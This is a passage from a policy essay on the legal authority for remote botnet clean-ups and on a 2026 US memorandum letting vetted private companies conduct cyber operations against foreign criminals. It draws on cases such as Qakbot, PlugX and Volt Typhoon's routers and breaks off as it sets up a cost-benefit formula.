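President Trump created that programme in a White House memorandum to federal agencies, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It surprised people who had believed the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense* reported that he said after the March strategy that the administration did not aim to enlist companies for offensive operations.

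Only American companies may take part. They must pass vetting of their technical skill, past performance, premises and staff, and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks the contract. Officials must review each company at least once a year.

The targets are foreign groups that commit crimes by computer against Americans or American interests. A group doesn't qualify if it is part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one, but officials are to assume that neither is true unless they have clear intelligence to the contrary. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, note that this allows operations against criminals who receive some support from a state.

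Companies may propose surveillance or "effects" operations. A surveillance operation secretly enters computers, without permission from whoever owns or runs them, to collect information. An effects operation disrupts, alters or destroys computers or the data on them. Two directors, one from each department, must coordinate on every plan and approve it in writing before anyone acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

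The programme is quite different from what people usually mean by "hacking back", in which a company that has been attacked strikes at the attacker on its own authority. Legalising that would take an act of Congress (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Tom Graves, then a congressman from Georgia, proposed bills to do so in 2017 and 2019, but both failed. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privately owned warships. Hackers licensed under the bill would share their profits with the government. Hardy reports that the bill was making no progress when the White House issued the memorandum, which relies instead on existing law enforcement powers.

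### What officials have still to decide

It is unclear whether companies will carry out the operations themselves. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) points to a phrase that lets the directors approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments". This suggests that government staff might do the hacking while companies find targets and build the tools, but other passages refer to operations by the companies. The law firm thinks the answer will greatly affect who is liable when something goes wrong.

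Clarke and colleagues ask which laws the departments will rely on, particularly when there is no ordinary criminal investigation. They also ask whether the companies will count as agents of the government and have to respect the constitutional limits on searches. A classified annex to the memorandum covers how officials are to choose targets.

The departments had until October 11 to write the operating procedures. They don't appear to have announced any, though they could have adopted procedures without publishing them. The directors' first report on the programme is due to two White House officials in February 2027. The memorandum doesn't require the report to be published or sent to Congress.

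The White House provided no new money either. Mayer Brown points out that the government already hires companies to develop cyber tools and support operations, so it is unclear how the programme would lead to more such work. In September, however, the FBI published a strategy that prioritises disrupting criminals and treats partnership with industry as a way to do it. Hardy adds that Brett Leatherman, who defended Operation Masquerade, wants lasting partnerships with companies instead of help with one case at a time.

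### Whether innocent owners' machines are covered

The memorandum is about attacking criminals, not repairing their victims' computers. The White House requires rules to ensure that operations target only the foreign criminal groups, and it doesn't mention removing malware or notifying owners. But criminals often work through other people's computers, and how the public rules treat those computers depends on where they are and who controls them.

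An infected router in an Ohio home is outside the programme's normal scope. Any action directed at an American first needs any authorisation the law requires, which could be a warrant. If a company finds that it has unintentionally targeted an American, a computer in the United States, or one abroad that an American controls, it must stop, limit the consequences and report the mistake.

A household in Brazil has less protection. The rule on targets should prohibit an operation aimed at the household, since it isn't a criminal group. But a company might target a criminal group through the household's router, and the definition of an effects operation isn't limited to equipment the criminals own. The public text doesn't explicitly require a company to stop when it finds that it has disrupted an innocent foreigner's computer. The operation must still comply with international law, and the classified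 annex may add protections.

The memorandum gives companies no general licence to clean up infected computers, in America or elsewhere. An official could conceivably approve an operation that disabled malware on foreign bystanders' computers to disrupt the group behind it. That would resemble the FBI's router operations, except that the owners would be abroad and an American judge might not have reviewed the plan.

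### Mistaken targets

Criminals try to make their attacks appear to come from other people. eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* quotes the consultant Pareekh Jain, who said that they hide inside real companies' networks, hack household devices and rent cloud servers with stolen credit cards. Nick Carr of Microsoft, which has long experience of botnet cases, is most worried about working out who is responsible for an attack, because people are "regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents".

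Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told NPR that he doesn't want to take part. He imagines a company trying to take down criminals' servers in a data centre and also taking down a hospital's (WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*). Microsoft caused a milder accident of this kind at No-IP, even though it had a court order and a plan to spare legitimate users.

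Supporters can answer that two departments will have to review every plan, whereas nobody in government reviews a vigilante's. Joshua Steinman, who worked on cyber policy in Trump's first White House, trusts the people in charge to be "very measured in their initial efforts". Uren, whom Hardy quotes, called the memorandum "unexpectedly measured". Review will catch some bad plans. But if the company that wants to act also supplies the evidence about the target, officials need enough expertise to check it themselves, and part of the argument for using companies is that the government doesn't have enough experts.

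The programme may involve less disruption than its critics fear. Arthur Tellis, a former Defense Department staff member, told NPR that companies would probably be better at surveillance. Surveillance is less likely to break a bystander's computer, though it still means entering computers without permission.

### Liability and foreign law

A company that follows the government's instructions could still be sued, and might have to pay for its own defence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets people who suffer a loss from unlawful hacking sue whoever did it. It exempts the lawfully authorised activity of law enforcement agencies, but Cooley considers it unclear how far the exemption covers a private firm acting for one. Hardy, citing the lawyer Jill Goldenziel, writes that no court has tested the question.

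The memorandum gives companies no express immunity, though their contracts with the government could shift some of the risk. In March, the law firm WilmerHale had already advised companies to get explicit government instructions for every part of an offensive operation, so that they could show the government was in control throughout (*Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026). The advice is sensible, but a firm that must wait for instructions at every step loses some of the speed that is supposed to make it useful.

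A contract with the American government gives no protection from another country's courts. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, told NPR that the companies' overseas operations will "assuredly" break the laws of many of the countries where they take place. FBI agents who act abroad have a similar problem, but company employees may be easier to arrest. The Record's *Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals* (2026) describes fears that they could be arrested and extradited, as happened to a Chinese citizen whom Italy arrested while he was on holiday and sent to the United States. American prosecutors accused him of working for a company that hacked American firms for the Chinese government. The United States would be in an awkward position if it argued that a government contract excuses its own hackers but not China's.

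Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that if an operation hits criminals whom a foreign state protects, that state might retaliate against American firms, including some that had nothing to do with the programme. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told The Record that the administration should have gone to Congress for the necessary powers and procedures. A statute could at least settle who pays an injured bystander in America, but it could not make the hacking legal in another country, such as Brazil.

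### Paying companies to find targets

The programme lets a company sign commercial agreements with businesses and local agencies that supply information about threats, and then propose operations against those threats. Jason Kitka, a former official at Cyber Command, called this "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats" (CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo* (2026)). A firm that earns money from operations has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous a group is, or to prefer a dramatic disruption to a phone call. Shadowserver, a non-profit that mostly helps people clean up, has less reason to do either.

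Hardy, by contrast, expects the programme to attract too few of the people it needs. He sees no apparent financial reward in the memorandum, considerable legal risk, and a $1 million bond that a company could lose for "non-compliance", a term nobody has defined. Both critics could be right about different firms. A large security company with foreign customers has a lot to lose from an arrest or a lawsuit, while a start-up may accept the risk to win a government contract. The programme could then end up with the applicants who have the least to lose if they attack the wrong computer.

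The pay would matter less if the contracts tied it to results that owners and victims care about, such as fewer infected machines. Steinman defends the programme on the grounds that private firms are faster. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) cites the $20.8 billion that Americans reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. That is a strong reason to try something, but it doesn't show that more disruption would reduce the losses. Wysopal agrees that ransomware and scams are getting worse but doubts that it would, because new criminals keep replacing the old ones.

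## What legal authority covers a repair without consent

FBI agents usually rely on a search warrant when they repair a stranger's computer. Police mostly use search warrants to collect evidence, and American lawyers disagree about whether one can also authorise a repair. European police have relied on seizure orders or a prosecutor's approval, and a few countries have passed laws that explicitly cover such operations.

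### What Rule 41 allows

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. Until December 2016, it generally let a judge approve searches only in the judge's own district, one of 94 in the United States. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, argued in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants for Certain Remote Searches* (2016) that agents might need up to 94 warrants at once to free the computers in a single botnet.

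An amendment, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), lets one judge authorise investigators to access computers remotely in many districts, search them, and "seize or copy" information. It applies when they are investigating the crime of damaging computers, and the computers must have been damaged without authorisation and be in at least five districts. Damage includes any impairment to data or a program, so a malware infection will usually qualify.

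The five-district condition depends on how widely malware has spread, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. The eight computers in the Snake case could meet it because they were in five states, while two thousand infected computers in one city would not. The FBI could still ask a local judge for an ordinary warrant to cover those. The amendment doesn't require agents to warn owners first or to show that a repair is safe.

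Congress never voted for this change. Congress has given the Supreme Court authority to write rules of procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) explains. The Court sent the amendment to Congress in April 2016, and it took effect that December because Congress did not block it. Rules made this way may not alter anyone's substantive rights.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had campaigned against the amendment, arguing that the old territorial limit stopped police from seeking out a sympathetic judge and that the new rule would expose innocent people to searches just because their computers had become part of a botnet. Caldwell replied that the amendment authorised no search or seizure that wasn't already lawful, and only ensured that some judge could consider the application. If that is right, the legal power to delete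 something remotely must come from the older law of search and seizure, not from the amendment.

### Whether deleting malware counts as seizing it

The U.S. Department of Justice maintains that agents seize malware by deleting it. Iftimie, who defends the Exchange warrant, points out that the power to seize has never been limited to copying evidence. Police also seize the instruments of a crime and take drugs from dealers. In the department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent likewise described the PlugX malware as both evidence and an instrument of crime, and described deleting it as part of the search and seizure.

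Joel Schwarz, a former cybercrime prosecutor, argued in a Bloomberg Law column that the Exchange operation misused Rule 41. He said the rule exists to help police gather evidence, but the FBI's main purpose was to clean the servers, and the code it deleted was itself evidence. Investigators who only wanted evidence would have stopped long before they had searched more than a hundred victims' servers, because the later searches would have added so little.

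That last point is weaker than it looks for the Exchange operation, because the agents copied each web shell before deleting it. It is stronger for PlugX, because the warrant authorised agents to delete the malware but didn't provide for keeping a copy from each computer, whereas police who seize drugs normally keep them at least until the trial.

The Supreme Court has defined a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it, and deletion certainly interferes. Judges have repeatedly signed warrants on this basis. The word "seize" can probably be read to cover deletion, even if few of the people who wrote the rule were thinking of malware removal.

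The department sounded less certain in 2017, when it used the new rule against the Kelihos botnet to redirect infected computers to a substitute server. According to Techdirt's *FBI Tries New Rule 41 Changes On For Size*, the government wrote in a footnote to its application that the law was "unsettled" on whether this was a search or seizure, and that it was asking for a warrant out of caution.

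Changing a setting is harder to describe as a seizure. An agent who blocks remote management on a router, as the FBI did in January 2024, doesn't take or copy anything. The Exchange warrant had expressly ruled out altering how the servers worked. The government could argue that closing the intruder's way back in is part of removing the malware, much as police might secure a door after clearing a building. That argument is reasonable for a temporary block that the owner can undo, but it would be a poor one for installing a patch, which may permanently change a program the attacker never touched.

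The legal scholar James Dempsey, whom Edgar quotes, said the government had "crossed a Rubicon" in the Exchange operation by entering the computers of people it didn't suspect of anything and deleting malware, with notice only afterwards, if at all. Iftimie agrees that the operation was new but thinks it was acceptable. They disagree more about what the same reasoning might permit later than about what happened in 2021.

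### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A warrant must specifically describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The founders were reacting to general warrants, which had let British officials search almost anywhere they liked.

The PlugX warrant covered any computer in the United States that had one version of the malware and contacted a particular server during a 14-day period. It named no owners or addresses. Schwarz questions how a judge can find probable cause when the papers don't identify the victims or the places. Edgar says the government answers that it specifies the code and the kind of device precisely, even if it doesn't know where the devices are or who has them.

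This answer is fairly convincing for a deletion command that works only on infected computers. The agents can't choose whose files to look through and don't see any files, so there is hardly any of the rummaging that general warrants invited. The answer is less convincing when the command's effects depend on how the owner has set up the machine.

Edgar is more worried about how the power will be used next. He asks what would stop prosecutors from deleting file-sharing programs, or encryption software if Congress outlawed it. Schwarz imagines the FBI deleting every copy of a film to placate Saudi Arabia. The botnet provision doesn't allow any of these deletions, because it covers only computers that somebody has damaged without authorisation. Edgar acknowledges that limit, but notes that nothing prevents the rule from being widened again.

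Others defend the operations by comparing them to an emergency response. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *DOJ’s Sandworm operation raises questions about how far feds can go* (2022), April Falcon Doss compared the malware to armed bombs hidden on private property in several states, which she wrote the FBI would disarm without waiting for permission. In Just Security's *We’re From the Government, We’re Here to Help*, she also described removing malware before giving notice as almost unprecedented.

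The comparison fits an attack that is spreading by the hour, but it fits PlugX badly, because Chinese hackers had used that malware since at least 2014 and the American clean-up lasted four months. An agency with that much time could have tried to contact at least some of the owners.

### Telling the owner

The 2016 amendment gave officers the power to act remotely and a duty to tell people when they do. The draft published by the U.S. Courts (2015) requires officers to make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant and a receipt to the person whose property they searched or whose information they took. They may deliver these electronically.

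A judge may delay notice of a search if telling people immediately could have a bad result, such as the destruction of evidence. The delay can normally last up to 30 days after the search, or longer if the facts justify it. To delay notice when a warrant seizes stored electronic information, the judge must also find that the seizure is reasonably necessary. The government therefore makes a delay somewhat harder to justify when it calls deletion a seizure.

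In the PlugX case, the FBI asked to delay notice until January 11, 2025, for the same reason as in the Exchange case. The first warrant was dated August 28, 2024, so an owner whose computer the FBI cleaned that week may have waited more than four months to find out. The FBI then sent internet providers notices to pass on to their customers, with the warrant and receipt attached, and published an announcement for anyone the providers missed.

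This probably satisfies the duty to make reasonable efforts. But the owners may not read the notices, judging by how customers have responded to their providers' emails about infections.

### Nobody speaks for the owner

Only the government normally appears before the judge when it applies for a search warrant, because a suspect who knew about the search could hide the evidence. A defendant can challenge the search later, if prosecutors use the evidence in court. When the FBI used a single Virginia warrant to identify visitors to Playpen, a website for child abuse images, defendants across the country challenged it. Several courts held that the judge had exceeded her authority, though most still admitted the evidence.

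A clean-up rarely brings a defendant to court, because the hackers are usually abroad and the computers' owners aren't accused of anything. Shoba Pillay, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told CyberScoop in 2022 that she had heard of no pushback against earlier botnet operations. She thought the warrant addressed privacy concerns, but still asked whether it was "a bridge too far" for the government to delete things from private computers. Without complaints, courts have had little occasion to decide whether such repairs are legal.

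Iftimie regards the judge as a neutral arbiter who considers the effect on victims. Edgar replies that a judge's job in such a case doesn't include asking how well the operation would work or what might go wrong. Probable cause is a low standard that calls for common sense, not technical expertise. A judge who doubted the FBI's testing could ask questions, but would have no independent expert to check the answers.

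Scott Shackelford, a law professor, told CyberScoop that courts are becoming "de facto cybersecurity regulators". If so, they are regulating without the staff or opposing arguments that regulators usually have.

### If the repair breaks something

An owner whose computer stopped working after a repair would have few good ways to get compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for damage caused by its employees' negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. Government lawyers could argue that choosing to clean thousands of computers remotely was such a decision. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would face that law's exemption for lawfully authorised police work. Rule 41 also lets people ask for the return of seized property, but this would not help an owner if the government seized only malware.

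The owner would also have to prove that the FBI's command caused the fault, which would be difficult, especially if they had thrown the computer away months earlier. In the PlugX affidavit, the agent said tests had confirmed that the command didn't affect legitimate functions or files, but didn't say what an owner should do if the tests were wrong.

### Early European operations

A domestic warrant gives no authority over a computer in another country, because states generally may not use police powers on each other's territory without permission. Botnets routinely cross borders, and the first European operations largely did too.

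In October 2010 Dutch police took over servers belonging to Bredolab, a botnet that authorities estimated had infected up to 30 million computers. They used it to run a program on infected computers, many of them abroad, that displayed a warning but did not remove the malware. The police were acting in a criminal investigation led by prosecutors, but Dutch law then gave them no specific power to enter computers remotely. A law in force since March 2019 lets police do this for serious crimes, with an investigating judge's approval, and make data on the computer inaccessible.

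In July 2019, with a prosecutor's approval, the French Gendarmerie replaced a command server for the Retadup worm with one that sent the malware a command to delete itself. The antivirus company Avast had worked out that this was possible. The operation neutralised more than 850,000 infections, mostly in Latin America.

The server was in France, so French police had authority over it. It's less clear why they had authority over a computer in Peru. They could argue that they only answered a computer that had contacted them, as the Coreflood machines had contacted the FBI's substitute server. But the owner knew nothing about that contact, and the deletion happened in Peru. The owner would probably have been grateful, but would have had no obvious French office to complain to if something had gone wrong.

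German prosecutors used seizure law, much as American prosecutors do, to act against Emotet, malware that gave other criminals access to infected computers. *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022), a talk by one of the Frankfurt prosecutors, describes a "hybrid" court order that combined elements of seizure with technical measures and also covered systems the police discovered later. The prosecutors also relied on ancillary powers, which German law treats as implied by a main power. They asked the Dutch authorities to use the new Dutch hacking law for measures in the Netherlands.

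On January 26, 2021, police in eight countries took over the botnet and redirected more than 50,000 infected systems to police servers set up to preserve evidence. They also put their own file on infected computers. National response teams then had three months to warn owners through their internet providers. On April 25, the police file shut down its own processes and stopped launching at startup, leaving the criminals' version in quarantine.

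*Emotet-Takedown*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, argued that the federal police had probably exceeded their powers, and called for a legal review despite the operation's success. Iftimie adds that foreign police, not American agents, communicated with the victims' computers. If any of those computers were in the United States, their owners were in the same position as the Peruvian owner in the Retadup case.

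### PlugX and asking each country first

The French security company Sekoia tried to solve this problem. In September 2023 it took control of a server that computers infected with one version of the PlugX malware still contacted. This version spreads on USB drives and had reached more than 170 countries. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted the server every day, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*.

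The researchers found that they could command the malware to remove itself. They could also have left it alone, since the botnet seemed to be dead. But *Unplugging PlugX*, Botconf's summary of their conference talk, warns that anyone who gained control of the server's address or could intercept the traffic could revive the botnet.

Sekoia let each country's police, cybersecurity agency or emergency response team decide whether to clean the computers, rather than doing so on its own authority. It called this approach sovereign disinfection. A country that agreed would send Sekoia a list of networks to clean. For three months, the server would then reply with a removal command only to infected computers on those networks.

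The list was necessary because an internet address doesn't always reveal where a computer is. Someone in one country may connect through another by satellite or private network. Approving cleanups by network reduces the risk of cleaning a computer in a country that hasn't agreed, but can't eliminate it.

Sekoia offered two methods. One used the malware's own command to delete itself. The other ran additional code that could also clean an attached USB drive, which would have done more to prevent reinfection but required accessing a device that might hold the owner's files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign mostly used the simpler method. Neither method could reach computers without an internet connection.

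The Paris prosecutor's office and the Gendarmerie supervised the work. Of the countries that responded, 34 asked for data about infections on their networks, 22 were interested in cleaning, and ten went ahead with it. The server sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or because some were reinfected from USB drives.

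Asking permission thus limited the cleanup. It covered only ten of 170 countries, and the addresses cleaned were perhaps 6% of those that had contacted the server on a typical day, though this comparison is rough because addresses change. The Retadup cleanup, for which the French asked nobody abroad, reached far more machines. But the governments that declined had been given a choice, and many more governments received data they could use to warn owners.

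In the United States, the FBI joined the operation under its own warrants. A Pennsylvania court issued the first in August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and eight more followed because infected computers contacted the server at different times. The FBI and its French partners first used the server to get each computer's internet address, so that they could send the deletion command only to computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired on January 3, 2025, they had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025).

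An American judge approved what happened to American computers, even though the server was under French control. The owners were not involved, and the department said they were typically unaware of the infection. Sekoia's method obtains the consent of states, which does not answer Schneier's objection that the person to ask is the owner.

### New laws in Germany and Japan

Germany has since decided to give its police explicit powers. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed a cybersecurity law on November 12, 2026 with the votes of the governing parties (*Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz*, 2026). The upper house then approved it (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026).

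The German government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), addresses questions that American warrants leave open. It would give the Federal Police and the Federal Criminal Police Office powers to prevent harm, separate from their powers to investigate crimes, so Schwarz's complaint about misusing an evidence rule wouldn't apply. The agencies could order someone to stop running a dangerous system, redirect or block its traffic, or read, delete and alter data on it without the owner's knowledge.

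The bill requires the Federal Police to limit the intervention, as far as technically possible, to data connected with the attack. When they finish, they must reverse their changes, unless that is impossible or would defeat the purpose of the intervention. The bill also allows measures that unavoidably affect third parties.

The Federal Police need a judge's order when they enter a private system without consent in a way that makes it possible to collect data. There must also be an urgent danger, for example to someone's life or to many people's computers. But a system counts as private only if somebody uses it personally and it can hold enough data to reveal a good deal about their life. On that wording, a company's email server would seem to fall outside these requirements, and a simple router might too.

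The judge decides without hearing the owner, as in the United States. In an emergency, senior officials can give the order themselves, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.

Bitkom (2026), which represents German technology companies, accepts that the state needs to be able to do more, but warns that such deep intrusions could create new security risks and burden companies that have nothing to do with an attack. Sven Herpig, a German cybersecurity researcher, had told the interior ministry that it should spell out the risks, including accidental damage to others, before widening anyone's powers.

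Japan passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025. Unlike NOTICE, it lets specially designated police officers, and in some cases the armed forces, enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. An independent commission must normally approve each operation beforehand, and if the server is abroad, the foreign minister must be consulted. The powers to disable servers were due to start by November 2026, and the rest of the system in 2027.

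Under both the American memorandum of August 2026 and the Japanese law, the state may sometimes act abroad without the consent of the country where the server is. Consulting Japan's own foreign minister does not amount to asking that country. Shackelford worried that other governments would copy the FBI and go further.

### What a purpose-written statute would have to settle

Edgar wants Congress to replace the warrants with a law for cases where voluntary measures have failed. It would cover only devices hijacked from innocent owners. An operation under the law could not interfere with a device's legitimate functions or copy anything else on it. Judges could get independent technical advice, and the government would have to audit each operation and report any mistakes to the court.

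The audit would at least give the court a record of the results. The requirement not to interfere with legitimate functions is harder to apply, because an owner may rely on a setting that the agents change. A statute would have to specify whether agents may change settings or install patches and, if so, whether owners must be able to undo those changes.

The law would also have to say how hard the agency must try to reach owners first. A fixed waiting period would suit an old infection like PlugX but be dangerous in a fast-moving attack, so the law might instead require the agency to explain to the judge why it couldn't wait. Congress would also need to decide what happens when an owner refuses. Owners of computers infected with Coreflood could opt out, and a hospital with a fragile old system may have a good reason to want the same right. Where secrecy makes opting out impossible, the court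 could appoint a lawyer with technical help to argue the owners' side.

For computers abroad, a statute could require the government to get the other country's consent first, as Sekoia did, with an exception for emergencies. That would leave many machines infected, but it would give the United States a better argument for requiring the same consent when a foreign police force wants to repair computers in Ohio.

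Edgar's outline doesn't mention compensation. Few owners would sue over a $100 router, so a simple fund could pay those whose devices stop working after a repair. If the repairs are as safe as the FBI says, the fund would cost very little.

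## Whether the repairs last and what they break

The cost of a compensation fund would depend on how often repairs go wrong, but officials have published very little about that, and little about how much good the repairs do. Agencies announce how many machines they cleaned, but that number doesn't measure how much harm they prevented, because some of those machines may be infected again a month later and criminals who lose a botnet can find other ways to rob people.

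*Marked for Disruption* (2021) notes that although many takedowns have been described, few studies examine how the criminals responded. Even a botnet's size before a takedown is uncertain. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, concluded in an older report that size estimates were reliable only to a very limited degree, and that the people quoting them rarely explained their method.

### Qakbot

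Qakbot spread mainly through email and let its operators install other malware on infected computers. The operators sold this access to ransomware gangs. In its search warrant application, the US Department of Justice (2023) said the operators' records showed fees corresponding to about $58 million in ransoms over a year and a half. One infected company lost more than $10 million.

From August 25, 2023, the FBI and its foreign partners sent infected computers a program that removed the Qakbot malware and disconnected them from its botnet. The FBI had tested the program and reviewed its code for side effects. The program did not remove other malware that criminals had installed through Qakbot, so a ransomware gang could still have access to a computer after Qakbot was gone.

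The figure of 700,000, which news reports often gave for computers freed, refers to infections, not to computers that the FBI cleaned. The warrant application used it for computers with an active infection at some time between September 2022 and June 2023. Shadowserver (2023), which received data from the criminals' own database, used it for infections recorded over four years, some of them on researchers' test machines. It is odd that the same number fits both periods. The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* doesn't give the number of computers cleaned. Krebs on Security (2023) put it at "tens of thousands".

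The best-known outside count from before the operation is much lower. The security company Secureworks saw about 10,000 infected machines in 153 countries over four months, according to The CyberWire, though Secureworks may have been watching only part of the botnet. No outside researcher appears to have published a count from after the operation. Shadowserver usually records infected machines as they call in for instructions, but it explained that this would no longer work because the FBI had deleted the malware that made the calls.

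The people behind Qakbot carried on. Cisco Talos, a security research group, linked them with moderate confidence to a ransomware email campaign that began in early August and continued after the takedown. Talos concluded that the FBI had probably hit the gang's command servers but not its system for sending email. Qakbot itself reappeared on December 11, three and a half months after the takedown was announced. SC Media reported that Microsoft had seen a new version in a small campaign against the hospitality industry. Emotet had also come back within a year of its takedown.

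The December campaign targeted new victims, so it doesn't show that Qakbot returned to the computers the FBI had cleaned. Nobody has published how many of those computers stayed clean.

It does count against the claim that the operation prevented a lot of harm, as does an indictment from May 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, the alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, and his partners switched to tricking companies' employees into letting them in, and were still attacking American victims this way in January 2025. These are allegations, and Gallyamov has not stood trial. The clean-up must have prevented some attacks, because the gang could no longer sell access through Qakbot to the computers it had lost. But tricking employees one company at a time may be slower than running a botnet, or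 just as profitable, and no public figures show which.

### The KV routers

In December 2023 the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had been using to hide where its attacks came from. Most of the routers were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received patches. Restarting a router also removed the malware, called KV, but the hackers could then put it back. The FBI temporarily blocked their way in.

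A restart also removed the FBI's block, so owners who followed the usual advice to regularly restart their routers lost its protection. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warned that the routers were still vulnerable and urged owners to replace them.

In its warrant application, the US Department of Justice treated this as a way of respecting owners, who could undo whatever the FBI had done. It also noted that some routers run for a long time without a restart. The FBI accepted a less durable repair that was also less likely to do lasting damage. If the commands had caused a fault, restarting the router, which is the first thing many people try, would presumably have fixed it.

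Outsiders could measure what happened next much better than with Qakbot. Black Lotus Labs is a research team at the telecommunications company Lumen, and its *KV-botnet* draws on traffic crossing Lumen's network. A judge signed the first warrant on December 6. Between December 8 and 11, the hackers contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet, apparently to rebuild what they were losing.

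About 21% of those devices were in contact with the hackers' server on more than one day that month, and Black Lotus Labs treats this as the rate of reinfection. This is a rough measure, because a second contact doesn't prove a second infection. It also can't be used to estimate how many of the FBI's repairs failed, because the devices were spread around the world and the FBI cleaned only American routers.

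The attempt to rebuild seems to have failed. By the end of January the researchers had found no new command servers, and they judged the KV group of devices inert. In 2026, Black Lotus Labs still described the group as largely defunct. This is good evidence that an intervention can last, but the FBI wasn't solely responsible, because Lumen had also been blocking traffic to the hackers' servers since December 12.

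The same hackers had a sister network called JDY, which searched the internet for vulnerable targets. The FBI doesn't seem to have targeted JDY, yet it shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024, perhaps because the hackers were busy trying to save KV. By 2026 it had recovered to more than 1,500 devices, from a wider range of manufacturers. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and related organisations.

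In November 2024 another company, SecurityScorecard, claimed that Volt Typhoon's botnet had come back much sooner, and that the hackers had compromised 30% of the visible routers of two old Cisco models in 37 days. But according to Cyber Daily, the connections dated from December 1, 2023 to January 7, 2024, which overlaps with the FBI's operation. JDY then consisted entirely of those two models, so SecurityScorecard may just have seen JDY before it recovered.

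The hackers' real aim was to get into American infrastructure, and as Edgar points out, nobody knows how much losing the routers hindered them.

### Counting attacks instead of machines

In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Collier and colleagues measured harm more directly. They studied two rounds of police action against services that flood websites with traffic for paying customers. After the first, in December 2022, the worldwide volume of such attacks fell by 20–40% but recovered in about six weeks. The second, in May 2023, had almost no measurable effect. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* adds that customers spread out across smaller services.

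In these cases, police seized services and didn't repair anyone's computer. An infected machine may be harder to replace than a website. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that harm falls in proportion to the number of machines cleaned.

### Recorded damage

| Intervention | Recorded damage | Who could notice and complain |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine by an internet provider | Shops and a clinic lost their connection; about 10% of customers complained | Customers, who knew who had cut them off |
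| Domain seizure (No-IP, 2014) | Up to four million internet names, by No-IP's estimate; far fewer, according to Microsoft | Customers, and No-IP on their behalf |
| Counter-worm (Welchia, 2003) | Flooded networks and unstable computers | Network administrators |
| Deliberate disabling (BrickerBot, 2017) | Destroyed devices, in unknown numbers | Owners, who often couldn't tell the cause |
| Deletion with written consent (Coreflood, 2011) | None reported after about 19,000 commands | 24 organisations that had agreed to it |
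| Repairs under warrant since 2021 | None widely reported | Owners, if a notice reached them |

Based on this record, repairs under warrant look far safer than worms or domain seizures. Edgar wrote in 2024 that the warrants had worked "apparently without negative consequences". The FBI's advance testing supports this. For the KV botnet, the FBI tested every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the network.

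But damage was also easiest to see in the interventions with the worst records. Accurso's *FBI Works to Expand Court Authority for Its Offensive Cyber Operations* reports that after the Qakbot operation, by contrast, an FBI official told NBC News that victims would not hear that the bureau had fixed their computers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*, people could check two websites to see whether the criminals had stolen their passwords, and Shadowserver sent lists of past infections to network owners and national response teams.

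The KV owners were due to get a notice through their internet providers, but the FBI had asked to delay it for up to 60 days. As with the earlier operations, the lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing broke. The providers could easily get better evidence by comparing the share of affected customers who called for help in the week after a repair with the share of other customers who did.

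### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose an agency can send a repair command to a large group of infected machines. One way to decide is to compare the harm it expects to prevent with the damage it expects to cause. Acting pays if

q × r × H > f × D

Here q is the chance that someone will misuse a given machine, r is the share of repairs that last, and H is the harm from each misuse. The chance that a repair fails is f, and the damage from each failure is D. The figures that follow are invented.

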